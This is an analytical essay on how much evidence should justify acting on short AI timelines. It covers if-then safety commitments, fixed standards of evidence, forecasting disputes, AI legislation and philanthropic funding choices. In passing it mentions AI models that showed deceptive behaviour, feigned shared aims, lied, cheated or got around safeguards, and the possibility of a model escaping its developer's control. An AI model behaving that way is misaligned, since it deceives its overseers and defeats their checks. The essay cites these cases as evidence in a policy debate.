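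Winter and Bullock say that companies would hardly notice the burden. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They acknowledge that publishing information can expose trade secrets, and that flexible powers give officials more authority with less democratic control. They still prefer flexibility because fixed definitions go out of date. A vetoed California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind one of the best reasoning systems.

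They go too far when they recommend spending an almost unlimited amount on this work. They claim that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. That depends on the size of the benefit, and a tiny improvement might not repay the cost even once. In the waiting example, perfect readiness would reduce the government's expected loss from 10 to 2, so the government should pay at most 8 for it. Raising the stakes raises that limit, but then the argument depends on an estimate of the stakes, and that estimate needs discounting like any other.

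### Promises that take effect later

A government or company can also decide now what finding would make it act. Karnofsky (2024) describes promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model reaches a specified capability, and to delay deploying it if necessary. According to Transformer, Bommasani and his co-authors proposed something very similar, a blueprint that matches possible developments to policy responses.

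Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people can adopt these commitments without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent. A sceptic who thinks no model will reach the specified capability for decades should expect the promise to require little of them in the meantime. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks of this kind by 2024, and in 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks.

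But the commitment works only if a test detects the capability, the safeguards are ready in time and the company keeps its word. The LessWrong discussion *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* includes the objection that this means racing towards dangerous AI and hoping to be able to stop just before reaching it. Another LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that companies should pause, since models have now done these things or come close. This is an imperfect test, because its author chose the conditions after learning what had happened. Still, it shows that a finding that sounds alarming in advance may seem ordinary by the time it arrives.

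Companies have sometimes acted before they had proof. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cybersecurity capability as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for its unreleased Astra model and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September.

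In these cases the companies acted because they could not show that a model was safe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is reasonable when a safeguard's downsides are small compared with the harm it might prevent, because even a low probability of harm then justifies using it. Filtering dangerous requests, for example, costs a company much less than abandoning a model.

Promises to stop are harder to keep. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses loses more when its rivals are close behind, and its pause prevents less harm if they carry on, so both conditions raise the threshold for pausing. Dropping the pledge may therefore have been sensible for Anthropic, but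 anyone who had relied on it as a reason to wait lost that reason.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies release early versions of their risk management and improve them with experience, as they do with products. This gets safeguards into use sooner, but companies that can easily revise their promises can also weaken them.

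The waiting example gives a rough idea of how reliable a promise has to be. Suppose a government relies on a company's promise to take precautions, which would avert 90% of the loss and cost society 10 units. If the company breaks its promise, nobody takes any precautions. When timelines are short, the total loss is 20 units if the company keeps its promise and 100 if it doesn't. If the company is equally likely to keep or break its promise, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 60, or 12 units, which is worse than preparing now. Waiting is at least as good as preparing now only if the company is at least 62.5% likely to keep its promise.

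Winter and Bullock suggest that regulators could write conditional rules of their own, which would stop a company from dropping a commitment when it became expensive. Someone outside the company would still have to establish that a model had met the condition. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check, before a model is released, its developer's own decision that the risk is acceptable.

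## Why science, courts and governments use fixed standards of evidence

Officials who judge each warning on its merits will sometimes get it wrong, because lobbyists bring them one-sided estimates and the officials' own careers may depend on the answer. Outsiders also can't see how they reached their decision. With a fixed rule, such as acting only on findings that an independent team has replicated, outsiders can check whether officials complied, and lobbyists gain less by exaggerating. However, the rule will exclude some good evidence along with the bad.

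Suppose a ministry hears 100 warnings about new technologies, of which 10 are true. As with the emergency plan in the earlier example, ignoring a true warning loses 9 units and acting on a false one loses 1. With some invented error rates, the ministry's losses might look like this:

| | True warnings ignored | False warnings acted on | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 6 | 2 | 56 |
| Judgement by careful officials | 2 | 15 | 33 |
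| Judgement by officials whom lobbyists sway | 2 | 60 | 78 |

A fixed standard of evidence would improve the decisions of officials who listen to lobbyists, though careful officials decide better without one. Most officials probably think they are careful, and the public can't easily tell which ones are, so a fixed standard may be the safer choice even though it means ignoring some good evidence.

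The result also depends on how bad the mistakes are. If ignoring a true warning loses 99 units instead of 9, the rule loses 596 units and the swayed officials lose only 258. With these error rates, the rule does worse than even the swayed officials once a missed warning is more than 14.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule that works well for most policy could therefore work poorly for a sufficiently severe danger.

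### What courts and scientists give up

Ajeya Cotra is very worried about AI, but she defended strict standards of evidence in a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, subtitled "Will we agree about AI risks in time?" She compares science with the courts, which make jurors ignore rumours about where the defendant was, or their feeling that he looks shifty, although either might be a good reason to revise a probability. Scientists have similar norms about which evidence and arguments to admit, so science reaches the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, and more slowly than some individuals have. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause. By Cotra's reckoning, something like a scientific consensus took about another 80 years, and the UN's climate panel published its first assessment 94 years after his estimate.

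In return, people who started far apart can end up agreeing. Suppose one person gives short timelines a prior of 8% and another 0.1%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves them to 21% and 0.3%, and they will probably still want different policies. Evidence with a ratio of 10,000 moves them to 99.9% and 91%. Cotra doesn't expect people ever to agree on priors, but she thinks they can use science to find evidence with very large likelihood ratios.

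Scientists also have biases and conflicts of interest, and Cotra points out that it is easier to check whether they followed a specific norm than whether they are honest. One such norm is preregistration, publishing a study's plan before collecting the data. She doubts that relaxing these standards would help people who worry about AI. She expects that governments that relied less on science would be more likely to ban vaccines and adopt other "destructive crackpottery" than to regulate AI thoughtfully. Similarly, she thinks a legal system with looser standards would probably give the state more freedom to punish its political opponents rather than become a fast and reliable judge of probabilities.

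Arrhenius's case shows that strict standards can delay a correct conclusion by decades, but it is only one case in which speculation turned out to be right. A fair judgment of the standards would also count the speculative claims of the 1890s that scientists were right to ignore. Cotra uses the example to show that "speculative" need not mean "obviously wrong", not to refute the standards. She accepts that society should treat speculative and established claims differently.

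But she thinks that for AI these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than scientists can study it. Her example is METR's trial of AI tools, in which developers began avoiding the part of the experiment that forbade AI. In the ministry example, this is like saying that a missed warning is far more than 14.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the rule will miss more warnings than usual.

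Cotra proposes reaching a consensus faster. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and all of this has now happened. Researchers can study thousands of public examples of agents that lied, cheated or got around safeguards. Cotra thinks we are very unlikely to get evidence as robust as the evidence that tobacco causes lung cancer. But she hopes for enough agreement to motivate serious technical standards in time, and suggests that rapid progress in AI could also speed up scientific consensus.

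Faster progress gives researchers more to observe, but not more time to repeat each other's work. If AI saves them time by doing much of the repeating, people still have to decide whether to trust the AI. Most of her examples also concern how AI systems behave, and scientists could agree that agents cheat without agreeing on whether AGI is three years away or thirty.

Ajeya Cotra thinks a consensus forms partly through people noticing whose predictions come true, and she has tested her own. In January 2026 she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five others. By March she considered her separate forecasts for software much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In August she scored the ten tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had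 solved the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but were nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

Scoring the predictions still took judgement. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people doubted that the agents could write up the work well enough for a top journal, so that result was ambiguous. Cotra also used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they disagreed about whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI. Track records can narrow disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but people would still disagree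 about what the improvement means.

### Whether failures of peer review weaken the case

The participants in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* agreed that peer review often fails, but drew opposite conclusions. One, who wanted more checking, compared some critics of academic science to people who list the faults of liberal democracy and conclude that communism or anarchism must be better. Anyone who wants to replace journals with blogs and forum posts has to show that the replacements are more reliable. The participant granted that nobody in the thread had gone that far.

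The same participant thought half the problem with AI 2027 and METR's graph was how people presented them. Journal reviewers check how a conclusion is worded as well as the methods behind it. They would probably have required AI 2027 to state at the outset that its forecast rested on its authors' own judgement. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours spent $160,000 on a 34-minute video about the scenario, and according to the participant the video never mentions this reliance on judgement. But the participant thought a journal would probably have rejected AI 2027 outright. That would have done some harm as well as good, because titotal found errors in the model by examining code that its authors had released without waiting for a journal.

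Another participant suspected that effective altruists have an incentive to spread stories of catastrophe, because they attract recruits to the work the movement funds. High stakes could also discourage criticism. If a one-in-a-quintillion reduction in the risk of extinction is worth 100 lives, someone might feel obliged to exaggerate the danger or keep quiet about a flaw in the argument. The participant who raised this thought few people were lying outright but many were censoring themselves. Nobody in the thread offered data on how common this is. Even so, the possibility gives people who believe the stakes are enormous a good reason to want someone else to check their work.

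The commenter who denied any burden of proof concluded that imperfect studies are still evidence, whether or not a journal has approved them. One example was priming, the idea that subtle cues change people's behaviour. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had told readers that they must accept it because so many rigorous studies supported it, but the case for it later looked much weaker.

Peer review can be useful even if unreviewed studies also count as evidence. Suppose half of all studies are sound, and reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Then 73% of accepted studies are sound, compared with 22% of rejected studies and 50% of unreviewed ones. The reviewers have helped, and stricter ones would help more. But a reader who ignores every unreviewed study treats a 50% chance of being sound as zero.

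This commenter also held that only a formal procedure, such as a trial or an agency's rules, creates a real burden of proof. In court, a judge decides whether a party has met the required standard, and a higher court can correct the judge. Under fergusq's bar, nobody has the job of deciding whether METR's study has withstood enough scrutiny, so each critic decides alone, and one who dislikes the conclusion can always ask for another study. An informal bar therefore brings back much of the personal judgement that a rule is supposed to replace.

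A legislature could fix this by requiring a regulator to act once, for instance, two independent laboratories have shown that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Companies would know what to expect, and a court could check whether the regulator had followed the rule. Until such a rule exists, the commenter is right that advocates of short timelines haven't broken one, although a sceptic may still think they should have to satisfy one.

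### What a government owes the people it restricts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a standard that applies only to governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology, they argued that governments should not rely on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds. But a government that limits people's freedom must explain why, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the explanation should not rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This duty is greater when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than others, as a ban on releasing models openly would. They did not object to companies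 using such forecasts in their own decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

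A forecaster with a reliable theory needs fewer precedents. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how much rarer large ones are. The closest equivalent for AI is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain and estimate how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far more tenuous than the astronomers', and the assumptions don't address whether people would lose control of AGI.

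Without precedents or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

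Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not settle who is right, because it shows very little about skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

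Those numbers are so large mainly because of how the comparison was set up. When two people answer different questions, chance differences between the questions outweigh a small difference in skill, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough to reveal that difference. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough under either rule. That is still a lot of rare events, and someone who predicts shipwrecks well may be bad at predicting extinction. But exaggeration of rare risks can be detected in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

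They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty for calling an event impossible if it then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to pick the higher end of their range.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

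Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that using words instead of numbers hides how much they disagree. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "almost certainly" meant, they gave widely differing probabilities. Hickman disclosed that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus.

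One of Hickman's examples contains an error that supports her case. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. But a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Readers can find this inconsistency because Hickman wrote the estimates as numbers. If the person had called both events "very unlikely", nobody could have caught it.

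Hickman also describes how Metaculus forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The site's combined estimate was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A December article in *Foreign Policy* said an invasion was unlikely, and a February article from Al Jazeera said Russia would not invade. The forecast is impressive, but it is a single success that she chose after the event. Invasions also have many precedents, and the forecasters could watch troop movements.

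Her reply shows that numbers help people think and argue about a risk. It does less to answer the complaint about legitimacy, because the numbers are still guesses, however clearly stated, and a company barred from releasing its model would want to know why. Hickman partly accepts this when she writes that policymakers should care less about the exact spread of estimates than about what might come before a catastrophe.

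Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that policies restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh L. Englander, a reader of their blog (then called AI Snake Oil), objected that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would backfire. He concluded only that the uncertainty doesn't favour either restricting AI or leaving it unrestricted.

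Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This is good advice where such policies exist, but requiring every policy to meet that standard would rule out anything resembling insurance. Fire insurance wastes money if a house has a negligible chance of burning down, yet people buy it without knowing the exact chance.

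### From extinction to timelines

Forecasts of AGI are easier to defend than forecasts of extinction because they usually involve much larger probabilities. Suppose each event in a set has a true probability of 8%, and one forecaster says 8% while another says 25%. After about 40 independent questions, the first has roughly a 95% chance of having the higher score. Dozens of such questions about AI come up every year, but they are seldom independent and mostly concern benchmarks or revenue, while AGI will arrive at most once.

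Precedents are also somewhat more helpful for forecasting timelines than for forecasting extinction. Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 range from 1% to 18%, depending on which plausible comparison he uses. That range is wide, but much narrower than the hundredfold differences in the extinction tournament. But the objection to theory applies directly to timelines, because forecasts such as Cotra's own "biological anchors" rely on comparing computers with brains.

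The government's duty to explain itself also applies in full here. "Forecasters think there is a 25% chance" would be a poor reason to give someone whose business a law has closed. A government could give a better reason by citing METR's public data, which anyone can download and reanalyse, and explaining why AI's ability to complete longer software tasks makes a particular danger more likely. Some citizens would still reject the explanation, but they could say which part they thought was wrong.

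### A higher bar for extraordinary measures

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan set out a more flexible standard on their blog, *AI as Normal Technology*. Their 2025 essay of the same name argued that AI would change the economy slowly, because firms need time to build products and reorganise work. That argument offers little reassurance about misuse, because criminals don't have to wait for firms to reorganise. The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about the economy but disagreed about safety. He argued that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling some products.

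In response, Kapoor and Narayanan called a measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who wouldn't themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. In their view, the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. This is close to an action threshold, since the required support rises with the downsides of the action. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, and regard voluntary testing before release and US limits on chip exports as fairly modest measures.

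The history Kapoor and Narayanan recount explains why they want strong reasons for anything more drastic. In the 1990s, American officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide their communications, so the government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a similar expansion of state power over AI, and cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as an example.

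They also think restrictions would achieve little. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known. They estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. On that estimate, a ban would delay the harm by months and prevent little of it, so M in the earlier formula is small. They would rather spend money on resilience, by helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is worthwhile even if the danger turns out not to come from AI.

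The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan uses their own account of American government. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they acknowledge that the federal government is bad at all of this. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. If resilience takes many years and AI becomes dangerous in two, a few months' delay could be valuable. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but warn that a government that neglects resilience may be forced into harsher measures. Their case is also about people who misuse AI, so it gives less guidance about a model that escapes its developer's control, where the developer is the obvious party to regulate.

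Short timelines therefore affect their argument, even though it includes no date for AGI. Over 20 years of gradual change, governments would have time to improve hospitals' software and could treat a licensing system as a last resort, but anyone who expects only two years has to ask how much of that work governments will finish.

### What standards governments have used

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but said regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. He also objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He did not say how much evidence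 would have been enough, so his standard was closer to fergusq's informal bar than to a court's burden of proof. Supporters of the bill could not have known in advance how to meet it.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. None of these duties depends on when AGI will arrive. The law would be useful if AI improved slowly and still caused accidents, so it is much closer than SB 1047 to the policies Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended. SB 53 also produces evidence for later decisions.

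The 2026 calls to slow AI went further. In August, Cotra welcomed growing efforts to build "the option to deliberately pace frontier AI progress", so that development of the most advanced systems could be slowed if necessary. Building that option requires less evidence than using it. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

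The companies' support for slowing down is some evidence that the concern is sincere, because a slowdown could cost them revenue. But it could also protect the leading companies from smaller rivals, so a government would still need reasons that don't rest on the companies' word. Axios reported that President Trump rejected AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. That leaves the decision to one person's judgement, with no standard others could check.

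At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, the accord needs little justification, since it applies only to companies that agreed to it. How useful it is as a source of evidence will depend on what the auditors are allowed to publish. If they have to accept redactions like those in METR's study of Anthropic, the public will again have to take their conclusions on trust.

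## Deciding where to put money and working time

Donors can choose their own standard of evidence because, unlike governments, they restrict nobody when they give money away. Holden Karnofsky helped build two organisations, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, that chose very different standards.

### Two standards for giving

GiveWell places the burden of proof on charities. GiveWell (2009) asked them for programmes that researchers had studied "rigorously and repeatedly". Its *The wrong donation can accomplish nothing* (2016) argues that a charity can do exactly what it promises and still achieve nothing, and so rejects the common assumption that a charity does good unless someone is misusing the money.

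One charity reported that 93% of the people in its programme took their HIV drugs as prescribed, compared with 83% of people outside it. GiveWell was unconvinced, since people who join a programme about taking medicine are probably keener to take it. The evidence a charity must provide depends on what people already know about its kind of work, much as a prior determines how strong new evidence has to be. A charity that delivers vaccines only has to show that it delivers them properly, because trials have already established that they work. A charity that provides clean water has to show that people have less diarrhoea or are healthier in some other way, because clean water may do little without better hygiene.

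According to GiveWell's *Most Charities' Evidence*, most of the best charities don't have rigorous evidence of their own because it costs too much to collect. GiveWell's staff had expected them to have it, and now start with academics' independent studies instead. That works for malaria nets, which many charities have handed out in many places, but a donor who wants to prepare the world for AGI has no such studies.

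Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, said that Open Philanthropy would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. It would value a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It would not require strong evidence, because such evidence is expensive to gather and usually exists only for ideas that others have already funded well. Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

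Famous successes are a biased sample. Karnofsky answered that these philanthropists would have been on a fairly short list of prominent ones before they made their gifts, but their prominence doesn't show how many of their other bets failed. Later that year, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, offered $1,500 for a study that would count the successes.

Spreading money across many grants helps only if their chances of success are independent. A funder who makes 50 unrelated grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a 99.5% chance of at least one success. If all 50 are useless unless timelines are short, and the probability of short timelines is 30%, there is at least a 70% chance that every grant fails. The expected value may be just as high, but the funder should be prepared for that outcome.

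Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and its current policy is somewhat more cautious. *Hits-Based Giving* acknowledges that the organization's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to prefer a safer grant even if a riskier one has a higher estimated value. Coefficient Giving still doesn't require strong evidence, but it won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like, and its staff record forecasts and check them later. The commenter who denied any burden of proof had recommended a similar approach, accepting weak evidence but lowering the estimates that rest on it.

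GiveWell has also changed its approach, and now offers one fund for its top charities and another for any grant with a high enough expected impact. It warns that the first fund's strict standard may limit how much good that fund can do. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* shows that 71% of the $427 million GiveWell directed that year went to programmes outside the top charities, the first time a majority had done so. GiveWell attributes this to the top charities' funding needs that year and says its opinion of them has not changed. Even so, fergusq could not cite GiveWell as a funder that excludes every weakly supported programme.

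### How much money now goes to AI risk

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports its recent funding commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Readers can compare these with the total GiveWell directs to charities.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI work | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
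| GiveWell, all programmes | $397 million | $427 million | Close to $1 billion or more |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It also pays for part of the second row. According to GiveWell, it has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Coefficient Giving is therefore using both standards at once, with roughly six times as much money going to AI.

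Other funders are smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that year and puts AI's share at about 86%. Adding these figures together is risky because funders define AI safety differently and some grants are not public. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, points out that Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 is more than its public database shows for its whole AI fund.

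Much more money may become available for AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* models the wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, and in its base case the amount they could spend jumps in 2028. It warns that their wealth is a poor guide to how much will reach safety work. If the jump comes, a grant made now may be worth more than the same grant in 2029, when good projects will have more donors to choose from.

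### One grant, step by step

Suppose a donor can make a health grant worth 100 units of good or an AI grant that costs the same. The donor estimates that the AI grant is worth 1,000 units if timelines are short and 50 if they are long. With a 30% probability of short timelines, the AI grant's expected value is

0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 50 = 335.

The AI grant looks more than three times as good, but that estimate rests on weaker evidence, so the donor should shrink it. It remains the better choice as long as more than about 30% of the estimate is left, since 100/335 is 0.299. The action threshold depends on the discount:

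| Share of the AI estimate left | Probability of short timelines needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 10% | 100% |

Someone who puts the probability of short timelines at 30% should choose the AI grant if half is left after the discount, but the health grant if only a quarter is left. With half left, they should choose the AI grant even at 20%. Reducing the fraction left from a half to a quarter matters more here than a ten-point disagreement about the probability of short timelines.

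fergusq would probably start with the 1,000, having argued that most AI interventions achieve little. At a probability of 30%, the AI grant loses even without a discount if it is worth less than about 217 units when timelines are short. It might also do harm. One participant in a forum debate about AI spending pointed out that some donors had supported a charity that became a commercial AI developer, while others had paid lobbyists to try to stop AI development. Both gifts could have been mistakes, but they could hardly both have been good. If the grant has a 20% chance of backfiring when timelines are short and doing 1,000 units of harm, its value in that case falls to 600, and its expected value to 215. With half of that left, it barely beats the health grant.

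The commenter who denied any burden of proof would be more likely to dispute a severe discount. Suppose the average AI grant is worth 40 units and the evidence deserves a weight of one quarter. Shrinking the estimate of 335 towards that average gives 40 + 0.25 × (335 − 40), or about 114, which makes the AI grant the better choice. If the average is zero, the adjusted estimate is about 84, and the AI grant is no longer the better choice. Looking at what earlier AI grants accomplished would do more to settle the average than another forecast of AGI would.

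Like the government in the earlier example, the donor can wait for better evidence, as long as the grant will still be useful by then.

### The bet 80,000 Hours made

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and in March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping AGI go well. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argues that AGI might plausibly arrive soon, given the speed of recent progress and the resources going into AI. It also argues that people still have a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms are settled, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to help them.

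The organisation kept its old articles online but expected to do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It accepted that those areas would become more neglected and that it was "taking a bet" that might fail. Some activities outside AI competed with its AI work more than others. Adding a global health job to its job board takes little time away from AI, whereas every article on global health takes time that someone could have spent on an AI article.

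When 80,000 Hours announced its new direction, a forum member called Rocky replied that it was convincing but was sad about what it replaced. Rocky argued that a careers service covering many causes had taken thirteen years to earn people's trust and that nobody could quickly rebuild it. Rocky thought the organisation should have kept that service under its existing name and launched the AI work under another. Rocky added that if AGI is five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, whether or not they believe in short timelines. Staff replied that they might still set up a separate website, but that they had to decide what to do with their existing staff and site, and that the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was.

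A new name would have protected the old service's reputation, but it wouldn't have provided more staff to run both. Rocky's stronger point is about what the public loses if nobody else steps in. Another complaint, in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, was that although the change might be justified, the organisation had not been open enough or sought enough input beforehand.

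The announcement originally said that AGI was plausible by 2030. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" because its staff now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. They gave neither period a probability above 50%. 80,000 Hours kept the same strategy, which is consistent if the original case did not depend on the 2030 date. Similarly, the donor with a threshold of 16% has no reason to switch grants when the probability falls from 30% to 20%.

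But a strategy can also survive every revision because nobody is testing it. The organisation promised to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, but didn't name any figure that would count as one. A reader suggested a specific commitment, such as returning to a broader range of causes if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models had not passed a stated benchmark by 2030. This commitment would be imperfect, since benchmarks become outdated, but it would let outsiders see whether the strategy was failing.

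### Early plans and late plans

Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* (2026) that people should plan for a wide spread of dates rather than adopt "short" or "long" timelines. He is forecasting the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

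Even people known for short timelines spread their forecasts over many years. In one forecast that Ord shows, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. He assigns 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. By this forecast, someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

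Ord thinks officials are prone to two mistakes. One is to pick whichever credible arrival date for AI suits them, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as though it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which may not happen until the technology arrives. He wants governments to do much more to prepare in case AI comes early.

Ord is less worried that people who already work on AI risk will neglect short timelines, but he thinks they may be neglecting long ones. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, high unemployment, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a public much readier to regulate AI. Plans that depend on today's politicians would be less useful then, while a new research field or a well-established organisation could be very useful. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members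 pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, who have had thousands of times the impact Ord could have had by giving on his own.

Ord also considers writing another book, which he expects to take about five years to have any real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving by then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, about half the time it will still be their best option after they take AI into account.

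Uncertainty justifies a mix of plans only if returns diminish. If every extra million dollars did as much good as the last, a donor would do best to put everything into the plan with the highest expected value. But suppose the first, second and third million spent on early plans have expected values of 10, 6 and 3, and those spent on late plans have expected values of 8, 5 and 2. A donor with three million dollars would then do best to spend two million on early plans and one million on late plans, for a total expected value of 24. Spending it all on early plans would give 19.

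### Whether work on short timelines has more leverage

A commenter who agreed with much of Ord's essay still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, which is higher than Ord's 20% partly because it is for an earlier milestone. But the commenter's main argument was about leverage, meaning how much difference a given amount of work makes if it turns out to be needed.

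The commenter thought leverage is higher if AI comes soon because few people are working on the problem, plans are easier to make for a world that has changed little, and the danger is greater. People also tend to think more practically about the near future. Work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, and the commenter thought the reverse was less often true.

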